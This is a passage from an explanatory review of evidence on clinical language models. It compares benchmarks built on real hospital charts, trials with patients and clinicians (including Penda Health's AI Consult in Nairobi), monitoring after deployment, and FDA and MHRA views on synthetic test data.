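MIRA's researchers adapted their cases from *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (Hager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2024), which had reached the opposite conclusion two years earlier. That study used 2,400 MIMIC-IV patients with appendicitis, pancreatitis, or an inflamed gallbladder or colon. When the models were given all the information on 80 of these patients, their average accuracy was 16 to 25 points below that of four hospital doctors. The models did even worse when they had to request the information themselves.

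The models had basic problems reading charts. Llama 2 Chat recognized only 26.5% of low laboratory results as low, even with the normal range next to the number. Reordering the examination, laboratory results and scans changed its accuracy in diagnosing pancreatitis by up to 18 percentage points. Models often diagnosed better with one kind of test result than with all of them, so they would probably do poorly on a long chart.

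Hager and colleagues concluded that the leading models of the time were not ready to make clinical decisions on their own. But the rules for MIMIC data then prohibited sending records to companies such as OpenAI, so they could test only models that ran on their own computers. That excluded GPT-4, and the Llama 2 models they tested are now several generations old.

*MIMIC-Note-Extract* (November 2026) reports results for newer models on similar tasks. The version in which the model gathers the information covers 19 diagnoses. The table shows some of these results next to the 2024 results.

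| Model | Source | All information provided | Model gathers information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | Hager and colleagues | 58.8% | 45.5% |
| WizardLM | Hager and colleagues | 65.1% | 53.9% |
| Open Assistant | Hager and colleagues | 67.8% | 54.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | *MIMIC-Note-Extract* | 82.0% | 51.3% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | *MIMIC-Note-Extract* | 90.4% | 83.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | *MIMIC-Note-Extract* | 88.7% | 87.9% |

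Qwen 3.5 2B has two billion parameters and the older models have 70 billion each, but it did much better than they did when it received all the information. It lost 31 points when it had to decide what to ask for, while Gemini 3.5 Flash lost less than one point. Gathering information on this kind of task seems to be largely solved for good current models.

These comparisons are approximate because the two studies cover different patients and diseases. Judging by the margins of error in *MIMIC-Note-Extract*, one column probably covers about 2,400 cases and the other about 10,000, so the columns don't describe the same set of patients either. But these differences are unlikely to explain an improvement of 20 to 40 points, so the 2024 results are out of date as evidence about today's models.

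Sensitivity to order has been more persistent. Feng and colleagues still found it in 2026 models, in the experiments with published case reports.

### Similar patients with different diagnoses

To find difficult cases, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026, *SUP-MIMIC*) searched intensive care records in MIMIC-IV for pairs of patients with similar values on the measurements most relevant to a disease that only one of them had. In one example from the paper, one patient has bacterial pneumonia and the other has a flare of lupus, an immune disorder. The model receives one patient at a time, as a table of 448 measurements and other entries from the first day in intensive care, and predicts whether that patient has the disease.

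A pair counts as correct only if the model's output is yes for the patient with the disease and no for the other. A model that always gives the same answer therefore gets no pairs right, while guessing at random gets a quarter of them right on average.

GPT-4o was right about 68% of the patients in these pairs, but it got both patients right in only 37% of the pairs. Llama 3.3 was right about 58% of the patients and got both right in 20% of the pairs, below the 25% expected from coin flips. Yu and colleagues take the drop as a sign of fragile reasoning, but as in MamaBench, part of it is inevitable because both answers must be right. If GPT-4o's two answers were independent, it would get both right in only 46% of the pairs (0.68²).

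The two scores can also show how the models failed. Let b be the share of pairs where both answers are right and h the share where exactly one is. Each pair in the second group contributes half its patients to the accuracy, so

accuracy per patient = b + h/2

For GPT-4o, 0.68 = 0.37 + h/2, so h, the share of pairs in which it got exactly one patient right, is 0.62. Only one patient in each pair has the disease, so getting exactly one right means giving both the same answer. GPT-4o therefore failed to distinguish the two patients in about 62% of pairs, and it correctly identified the sick patient in nearly all the others. Llama gave both patients the same answer in about 75% of pairs and correctly identified the sick patient in about five out of six of the rest.

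The models mostly gave the same answer for both patients in a pair, probably in part because they had a strong tendency to say no. They seldom mistook the sick patient for the healthy one and the healthy one for the sick. Across the 13 models, the share of correct answers was 30 to 50 percentage points lower for patients with the disease than for patients without it. Asking which of the two patients was more likely to have the disease would show how well the models could tell them apart without this tendency. But hospital patients don't arrive in matched pairs, and a model that tends to say no will miss diagnoses.

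The 68% figure is easy to misread as a score on ordinary single patients, which the paper covers in a separate task. Llama scored 36% on that task, well below its 58% on the patients in the pairs. This contradicts the abstract, which calls the single-patient task easier. The paper's combined scores are also hard to trust. One of Llama's is 0.08 by the paper's formula but 0.16 in the table.

The design of the test may make models look worse than they would with a full chart. The models were given no notes or scan reports, and doctors often need a chest X-ray to diagnose pneumonia. Yu and colleagues also filled in some missing measurements, sometimes with the average value, which can make a sick patient look normal and two patients look more alike than they were. The correct answers came from diagnosis codes, which hospitals also use for billing. A disease the patient had may be missing from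 the codes, or a code may refer to a disease that began after the first day, too late to appear in the data the model was given.

These results are consistent with the good ones from Boston. The Boston study averages over a random sample of admitted patients, while *SUP-MIMIC* covers one difficult type of case, so a model could easily do well on the first and badly on the second. GPT-4o is also an old model, so its 37% result is weak evidence about current ones.

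### Finding contradictions

The pairs in *SUP-MIMIC* test conflicting evidence about a disease. In a real chart, the sources can also contradict each other, as the January list and the May note do. Kwon and colleagues had annotators compare 8,042 items between MIMIC-III notes and tables. They then turned those items into EHR-ReasonCon, a test of whether software can find the conflicts.

For example, to check a nurse's statement that a patient's blood pressure improved after a drug, the software has to find the right readings, work out which came before and after the dose, and decide whether they show an improvement.

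The team's own program first uses a language model to divide the note into topics and convert expressions such as "postoperative day 3" into dates. It then picks out the items that should have a counterpart in the tables, searches the tables with eight purpose-built tools, and labels each item consistent or inconsistent. With several language models, the program had better recall and precision than an earlier one called CheckEHR.

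Recall and precision matter here because accuracy alone would be misleading. About 73% of the items are consistent, so a program that never reported a conflict would be right about 73% of the time. Trained annotators working in pairs did not always agree on the labels either. Their agreement was 0.888, where 1 is complete agreement, and they settled their disagreements by discussion or by asking a physician.

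Even a perfect score on this test would leave part of the problem unsolved. The program is built only to find conflicts, whereas a model answering a doctor's question about vitamin K would have to detect the conflicting medication lists without being prompted. It would then have to choose which list to use, and the label "inconsistent" doesn't help with that. The program also doesn't check past history or future plans, because the tables mostly cover the current hospital stay. It would probably not check a medication list from an outpatient clinic months earlier.

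### Finding facts in long charts

The test closest to the man's forty notes uses much longer charts. In *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records*, Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026) built a test called BRIE from the records of 68 Stanford patients, who had a median of 400 notes each and a maximum of 9,319. Its 508 questions are ones a doctor might ask about a patient's past when admitting them to the hospital.

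Each reference answer consists of separate facts, typically five, and the main score is the share of these facts that a model's answer includes. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest when given as many of the most recent notes as it could take in. Its score was 0.78, which means it left out about one fact in five. With the same method, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.73 and GPT 5.4 scored 0.72. The worst combination of model and search method scored 0.28.

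The models rarely invented facts. In a sample of 50 questions, the chart supported 99.2% of the facts in their answers. Cahoon and colleagues conclude that models mostly fail by leaving information out, particularly when the answer depends on notes from several visits.

This is good news about invented facts, but a statement that the chart supports can still be false of the patient. If a model missed the May note and answered that the man takes warfarin, the January list would support that answer. Missing one fact can therefore lead a model to state something false, and a check for invented facts wouldn't detect the error.

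Giving the model only the 50 passages that software picked as closest in meaning to the question worked as well as giving it the newest notes, or better, and used 69% less text on average. Letting the model run its own searches step by step didn't improve on this. For Claude Opus 4.7, it lowered the score by 0.08 compared with reading the newest notes. In Synthetic Hospital, searching raised diagnosis scores but lowered summary scores. Both tests may therefore show that models searching on their own can find a decisive fact but tend to miss parts of a longer answer.

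The charts in BRIE are real, but a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote the questions and answers. Physicians reviewed 675 of these question-answer pairs and found 84% of the questions clinically relevant, but only 73% realistically phrased. The team kept a relevant question if at least one of its two reviewers found nothing missing, invented or irrelevant in the answer, so the other reviewer may have objected to an answer that was kept.

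The scores may also understate what models can do. Two good doctors might not include the same five facts. Cahoon and colleagues produced several acceptable answers to a question and found that marking against only one had underestimated the models. Synthetic Hospital's summary score has a similar but much more extreme weakness.

Real notes can also be hard to use even when they are short enough to read in full. *PHENO-RAG* tested models on 489 notes about patients with liver cancer, partly by checking whether they made the same recommendation as a team of specialists. The best model matched the team exactly in 18.2% of cases when given the original notes and in 66.9% when given structured versions. But with the structured versions it also received worked examples and passages from treatment guidelines, so it is unclear from these two figures how much of the improvement came from structuring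 the notes.

### Why real charts are an imperfect standard

Results on real charts are an imperfect standard for judging synthetic tests. A real chart can make a test too easy or too hard, and the test's answer key can be wrong.

Hindsight makes some of these tests too easy. Hager and colleagues and Ferber and colleagues both took the patient's history from the discharge summary, which a doctor writes at the end of the stay. They removed the name of the disease, but the doctor already knew it when deciding which details to include. If an endoscopy had found a bleeding ulcer in the man with black stools, his summary would probably mention his stomach pain and leave out his stiff shoulder. *Learning to Make Rare and Complex Diagnoses With Generative AI Assistance*, which used summaries from MIMIC-III, also warns that the summaries may still make the diagnosis obvious after cleaning. The triage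 notes in the study by Brodeur and colleagues mostly avoid this problem, because a nurse wrote them before anyone could know how the case would turn out.

Other steps in preparing charts can make a test harder than clinical practice. Hager and colleagues removed the conclusions from scan reports because many of them stated the diagnosis. A model used in a hospital could normally read those conclusions. Removing them makes the test of diagnosis stricter, but the results may underestimate how useful the model would be.

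A more serious problem is that the diagnoses used as the answer key can be wrong. Suppose 10 of 100 charts contain the wrong final diagnosis. Graded against those charts, a model that always repeats what the doctors wrote scores 100%, while one that correctly diagnoses every patient scores 90%. A tester who relied on these scores would choose the first model, which is wrong in the cases where a second opinion could help.

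Researchers can reduce this risk by checking the diagnoses. For MIRA, a physician reviewed 90 of the cases and judged every diagnosis correct. By the usual calculation, up to about 3% of the answer key could still be wrong. The result is reassuring, but it applies to eight fairly well-defined diseases, and the researchers had already excluded patients with a different initial diagnosis or too little information. An answer key for patients with vague or overlapping illnesses would probably contain more errors.

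Cleaning also removes many of the defects that make real charts worth testing on. Hager et al. and Ferber et al. both excluded patients whose records lacked an examination, blood tests or the necessary scans. When a blood test was repeated, they kept only the first result. For the man with black stools, that would hide a falling blood count, an important sign that he is still bleeding. A synthetic chart with forty notes, an outdated medication list and three blood counts could be a more realistic test than his real chart after cleaning.

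Of the tests in this section with a named hospital, all but BRIE rely on patients from Beth Israel in Boston. Beth Israel supplied the patients for the *Science* study and is the source of MIMIC, so the emergency department study, MIRA, *SUP-MIMIC*, EHR-ReasonCon and the study by Hager and colleagues all depend on it. Researchers also continue to reuse the same cases. *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* takes two of its three tests from MIRA and the 2,400 patients of 2024, though its third uses an independent source.

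Charts can differ greatly between hospitals, and a model's error rate may differ too. *Skill-guided agentic reasoning enables longitudinal synthesis of myeloma records at expert-level concordance* reports tests of one system on two collections of records about a cancer of the bone marrow. Patients had a median of 50.5 documents covering 5.5 years in a specialized cancer collection, and 29 documents covering 3.3 years in MIMIC-IV. The competing systems ranked in the same order on both, but the MIMIC-IV sample contained only 20 patients, so this is weak evidence that rankings carry over.

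Models may also have been trained on the test records. Researchers have to register to use MIMIC, which makes this less likely, but Ferber and colleagues can't rule it out and suggest reading MIRA's scores as a possible upper bound.

A hospital could avoid several of these problems by running a model on its own new patients without showing anyone the model's answers. The chart would still have all its defects, nobody would know the diagnosis yet, and the model could not have trained on the case. Physicians could grade the answers months later, after follow-up visits had corrected some early mistakes. Carneiro makes a similar point about training data in comments to the Science Media Centre, arguing that only a study of future patients can settle the question.

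## Trials with patients and clinicians

Running a model silently on new patients would still not test how people use it. In practice, people decide what to tell the model and what to do with its answer. The man with black stools might complain of tiredness and never mention the stools. His doctor might dismiss a correct warning that vitamin K doesn't counter apixaban, because the software has already raised ten pointless warnings that morning. The doctor might also follow an incorrect suggestion to give vitamin K. Chart tests, synthetic or real, don't measure the effects of these decisions, because the tester supplies the record and marks the model's answer directly.

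### Members of the public with a chatbot

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Mahdi and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK written scenarios about conditions such as a cold, anemia or gallstones. Participants had to work out what was wrong and choose what to do, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a family doctor. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that used its normal resources, such as a search engine. They also ran the models on the scenarios with no people involved. The publisher's press release, Nature Asia's *Medicine* (2026), gives the main results:

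| | Relevant condition identified | Right course of action chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People who used a model did no better than the control group. Testing the models alone would have overestimated by at least 60 percentage points how often users identified the condition. That gap is about twice the largest one in the breast cancer study.

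The drop in choosing the right action was much smaller, at about 12 points. This measure matters more for safety, because a patient who gets to the hospital in time doesn't need to know the name of the disease. But even someone who passed on every detail and followed the advice exactly would have chosen wrongly in about 44% of cases, because the models were not good at this on their own.

The researchers read 30 of the conversations to see what went wrong. Participants often gave the models incomplete or incorrect information, and the models sometimes gave misleading or incorrect information in return. Thirty conversations are enough to show that both problems occur, but too few to measure how much each contributed.

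The participants also weren't ill. They were reading about someone else, so they could reread a detail but couldn't answer questions the text didn't cover. Real patients know far more about their own symptoms but may be frightened or in pain, so the real gap could be larger or smaller. All three models are now old, and a newer one might ask better questions and obtain more of the missing facts.

### Simulated users

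Trials with more than a thousand people are slow and expensive, so developers often have a language model play the patient, as MIRA's researchers did. Bean and colleagues conclude that simulated interactions fail to predict the problems that real users bring. EMJ's *Why do AI Medical Assistants Fail in the Real World?* reports more specifically that tests with simulated patients did not predict how poorly people would do. Simulated patients might still rank models correctly or expose some kinds of failure.

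A simulated patient usually has the whole case in its instructions and reports it clearly and consistently, as MIRA's did. When a simulated user also makes the final decision, it reads the advice as a language model would, whereas a worried person might skim a long message on a phone.

According to the reanalysis of this trial in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, a better test could reproduce only 31 of the 61 lost points. A simulated user who described symptoms as badly as real people do, but always drew the right conclusion from the reply, would identify the condition about 64% of the time (95 − 31), nearly double the real figure. To match the trial more closely, the simulated user would also have to misread and distrust advice as often as people do. A developer could tune the simulation until it matched one trial, but would then need a second trial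 to check whether the match holds for another model.

### A checking tool in Nairobi

Clinicians know much more than the public about what to tell a model, and software can spare them from having to ask it anything. Penda Health, a network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, built a tool called AI Consult on this principle. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised year of practice, provide most of the care there. The tool checks their work during the visit:

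1. The officer finishes a part of the record, such as the notes, diagnosis or medications, and moves to another field.
2. The software sends what the officer has written so far, without the patient's identity, to GPT-4o. The instructions include a summary of Kenyan guidelines and examples of good and bad entries.
3. GPT-4o returns a color, a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concerns, and yellow is a warning that the officer can choose to open. Red is a pop-up that the officer has to acknowledge but can then ignore.

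The tool reads notes just written about the current visit, so these studies can't show how it would handle forty notes from three clinics. In the later study, only 1.5% of patients were over 55, so few of them would have had a history like that of the man with black stools.

### Fewer errors in the notes

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers almost 40,000 visits during the tool's rollout from January to April 2025. Penda treated this as quality improvement, not a formal trial, but it randomly chose half the clinicians in each clinic to get the tool. Physicians then rated the notes from 5,666 randomly selected visits without knowing which clinicians had used it.

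The paper gives the relative reduction in each kind of error and the number of visits needed to avoid one error. The last two columns below are calculated from those figures.

| Kind of error | Relative reduction | Fewer errors per 100 visits | Implied rate without the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% | 8.8 | 28% |
| Choice of tests | 10% | 3.6 | 36% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 5.5 | 35% |
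| Treatment | 13% | 7.2 | 55% |

These are large improvements, but the physicians judged each visit by its notes, and the tool comments on those same notes. If a red alert prompts an officer to write down a temperature she had already taken, the patient's care is the same, but the rater sees a more complete record and may count one fewer error. Errors fell most in history-taking, which fits this explanation, but this could also happen if officers asked more questions. In routine follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

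Korom and colleagues also had language models rate the visits. GPT-4.1's ratings showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 13% in the physicians' ratings. OpenAI makes both GPT-4.1 and the model that gave the advice, and perhaps GPT-4.1 gives better ratings to notes that follow such advice. A developer relying on GPT-4.1's ratings would have overestimated the benefit by about two thirds. OpenAI also funded the study, selected the physicians and took part in the analysis.

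### What happened to the patients

Another team, including three researchers from the earlier study, then ran a formal trial at Penda with patients' health as the main outcome. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult from April to July 2025. They assigned officers instead of individual visits because the tool's advice on one patient can affect how an officer treats the next.

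The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, or suffering a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which group each patient was in, and a panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed the reported events.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had the tool and for 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers did not. After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial didn't show a benefit.

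The raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions, and the mix of clinics is a likely cause. Officers with the tool saw 1,088 of the 1,489 patients at one clinic but only 90 of the 675 at another. If treatment fails more often at some clinics than at others, the raw totals combine the effect of the tool with the effect of the clinic, just as a different mix of charts distorts a test score. The adjusted figure is the better guide, but it is based on only 196 treatment failures.

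The trial also had too few patients to detect a modest benefit. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. If the tool reduced failures by 13%, as it did treatment errors in the earlier study, the rate would fall from 2% to 1.74%. A study would need roughly 130,000 patients to detect this reliably, by the usual calculation with the trial's own allowance for clustering. So the result rules out a large benefit, but it hardly contradicts Korom and colleagues.

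Some benefits may also take longer than 14 days to appear. In WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, a clinical officer named Njeri credits AI Consult with helping her catch an infant's heart defect she would otherwise have missed. A child like this might have had no obvious trouble for two weeks, in which case the trial would not have counted the missed diagnosis as a failure.

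As in the earlier study, the notes improved when officers had the tool. The physician panel reviewed 2,000 visits and rated the notes higher for diagnoses, treatment plans and completeness. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026), a news release from a research center involved in the trial, presents this as better decision-making. The results for specific treatments give that reading less support. Among patients with a fever, 42% received correct antibiotic treatment (including none, where none was needed) with the tool and 46% without it. The researchers also found no clear difference in the treatment of high blood pressure or malnutrition, or in incorrect malaria prescriptions. But these groups were small, so the results don't rule out an improvement in care.

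Two differences between the studies could have made the tool look less effective in the trial. During most of the rollout, Penda coached its clinicians to act on the alerts, while the trial added no incentives. The trial also began four days after the rollout ended, in mostly the same clinics. If the researchers reassigned officers for the trial, many in the control group had probably just used the tool for eleven weeks. Korom and colleagues found that among clinicians using the tool, the share of visits with an initial red alert fell from 45% to 35%, so the control group may have kept some of what it had learned.

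### Good advice that clinicians ignored

The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. It rated 918 as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 as neutral, and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed 195 alerts fully, followed 573 partly, and ignored 232. The panel thought the officer's response was not justified in 716 cases. Because it rated only 82 alerts neutral or worse, at least 634 of those responses were to alerts it considered mostly or definitely safe and appropriate.

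A simple formula shows why this matters so much. Let e be the share of alerts that are wrong, a the chance that a clinician acts on a wrong alert, and r the chance that a clinician fails to act on a right one. Then

share of alerts that end in a bad decision = ea + (1 − e)r

Suppose 4% of a model's alerts are wrong, and clinicians act on half of the wrong alerts and ignore 20% of the correct ones. Then 21.2% of alerts lead to a bad decision. Halving the model's error rate lowers this only to 20.6%, while halving the share of correct alerts that clinicians ignore lowers it to 11.6%. Apart from the 4%, the inputs are invented, but the example shows how a developer could improve a model's test score considerably with little effect on patients.

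During the trial, the 16 clinics recorded 27 hospitalizations and six deaths, and independent reviewers linked none of them to AI Consult. With no linked events among 4,693 patients, the true rate could still be anywhere from zero to about 1 in 1,600. At that upper limit, a network with 1,000 visits a day would have more than 200 such events a year. Agweyu and colleagues warn that the trial was too small to rule out rare harms. It also excluded patients who needed immediate emergency care, for whom bad advice could be most dangerous.

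### What monitoring can detect

No trial of practical size will find every rare harm, so hospitals also have to monitor the software after they start using it. In Penda's well-documented rollout, staff tracked the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the tool's last check of at least one part of the record was still red. For comparison, they also ran the tool invisibly for clinicians who didn't have access to it.

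After a month, the rate was only slightly lower for clinicians who could see the alerts than for those who couldn't. Staff reviewed the alerts, found them generally good, and concluded that clinicians were often not acting on them. Penda then appointed a respected colleague at each clinic to promote the tool and showed clinicians how their own rates compared with their peers'. The rate then fell substantially.

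Staff who sat in on consultations found two problems that a chart test would have missed. Replies were arriving too late to be useful because so many clinicians were now using the tool at once, so engineers rewrote the software to bring the average reply under three seconds. Some clinicians were also writing their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medication.

Monitoring of this kind works well for failures that leave a trace in the software: ignored alerts, slow replies, or a sudden rise in warnings after an update. Reports of adverse events can add cases where a patient visibly came to harm and somebody suspected the tool. Other failures are much harder to see:

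- **Errors that both the clinician and the model miss.** If a doctor orders vitamin K for the man with black stools and the model wrongly believes he takes warfarin, the light is green. The visit counts as a success.
- **Bad advice that the clinician accepts.** Following a wrong red alert turns it green, which improves the "left in red" rate.
- **Better notes without better care.** An officer can clear an alert by adding a sentence to the record.
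- **Facts that nobody wrote down.** A reviewer who reads only the chart can't know about the ibuprofen either.
- **Late or distant harm.** A patient may get worse months later and go to a different hospital.

To find the first two, a hospital would have to review a random sample of visits, including green ones. When Penda did something similar with an earlier version of the tool, its reviewers found no harmful advice in 99 usable cases, though the true rate could still be as high as 3%. To find the last two, the hospital has to contact patients, as the trial did. A fixed set of synthetic charts is also useful because staff can rerun it whenever the supplier changes the underlying model.

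### Regulators on synthetic evidence

Kenya's medical device regulator decided that AI Consult fell outside its remit. In the United States or Britain, software that advises on treatment may count as a medical device, and its maker then needs evidence that satisfies the regulator.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) covers synthetic data in its draft on AI devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). It asks companies that submit such data for a "comprehensive explanation of how the data were generated" and of why they suit the purpose. This leaves room for synthetic evidence, but the company has to justify it.

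Other recommendations in the draft make it harder to justify testing on tidy synthetic charts. The FDA accepts that developers may remove incorrect, duplicate or incomplete entries from training data, but test data should be processed only in ways that represent real use. Deleting duplicated notes from a test set would be acceptable only if the finished product deletes them too. The FDA also wants validation data to represent the intended patients, and it generally expects test data to come from different sites than those used in development. A synthetic chart doesn't come from any site, so the company would have to show what the chart represents.

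The draft is not binding. According to MedTech Dive, the head of the FDA's device center said in April 2026 that a final version was planned and that developers should validate AI in the population it is meant for. The final version is on an FDA list of planned guidance. In October, Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI guidance was among the agency's priorities for fiscal 2027.

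In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on language models, seeking comments on 26 questions. Lenz (2026) notes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI* (2026) summarizes one of the FDA's main ideas, a "competency assessment" loosely based on how doctors train. A product would first pass benchmarks outside the clinic and then have its performance confirmed in clinical use. Synthetic charts could plausibly contribute to the first stage, but not replace the second. The FDA also raises the possibility of monitoring the underlying model as well as the company's own product.

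Real charts can already count as evidence without a new trial. The FDA's *Real world evidence advancing regulatory decision making medical devices* describes how the agency relied on past intensive care records to support clearance of software that predicts dangerous changes in a patient's circulation.

Britain's regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), convened an expert group with the PHG Foundation, a health policy organization. The group's conclusions, in *Synthetic data for development of AI as a medical device* (Reich, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025), are more explicit than the FDA's draft. The group says that in most cases a company should not rely purely on synthetic data, and that it should generally rely on them less for riskier devices. It considers synthetic data useful for testing rare but dangerous situations and for comparing models under identical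 conditions. A company that relies heavily on synthetic data may need to collect extra evidence after launch.

However, these conclusions are not official MHRA guidance, and they mainly concern tables of structured data. Reich and colleagues do not cover free text, which includes the invented notes and letters used in most of the tests of language models, though they think some of their principles may apply to it.

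The MHRA has started to examine synthetic text in the AI Airlock, a program in which it works with the makers of new products to try out ways of regulating them. In one project, it worked with Philips to have a language model write radiology reports for testing, then used software and human experts to compare them with real reports (MHRA, *How the AI Airlock is charting a path for regulating AI*, 2025). In another, the team tested a summarization tool entirely on synthetic data (NHS, *Exploring the future of medical device regulation with the MHRA's AI Airlock*). The program's second phase ended in May 2026. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* recommends changes to the rules, but it isn't formal guidance.
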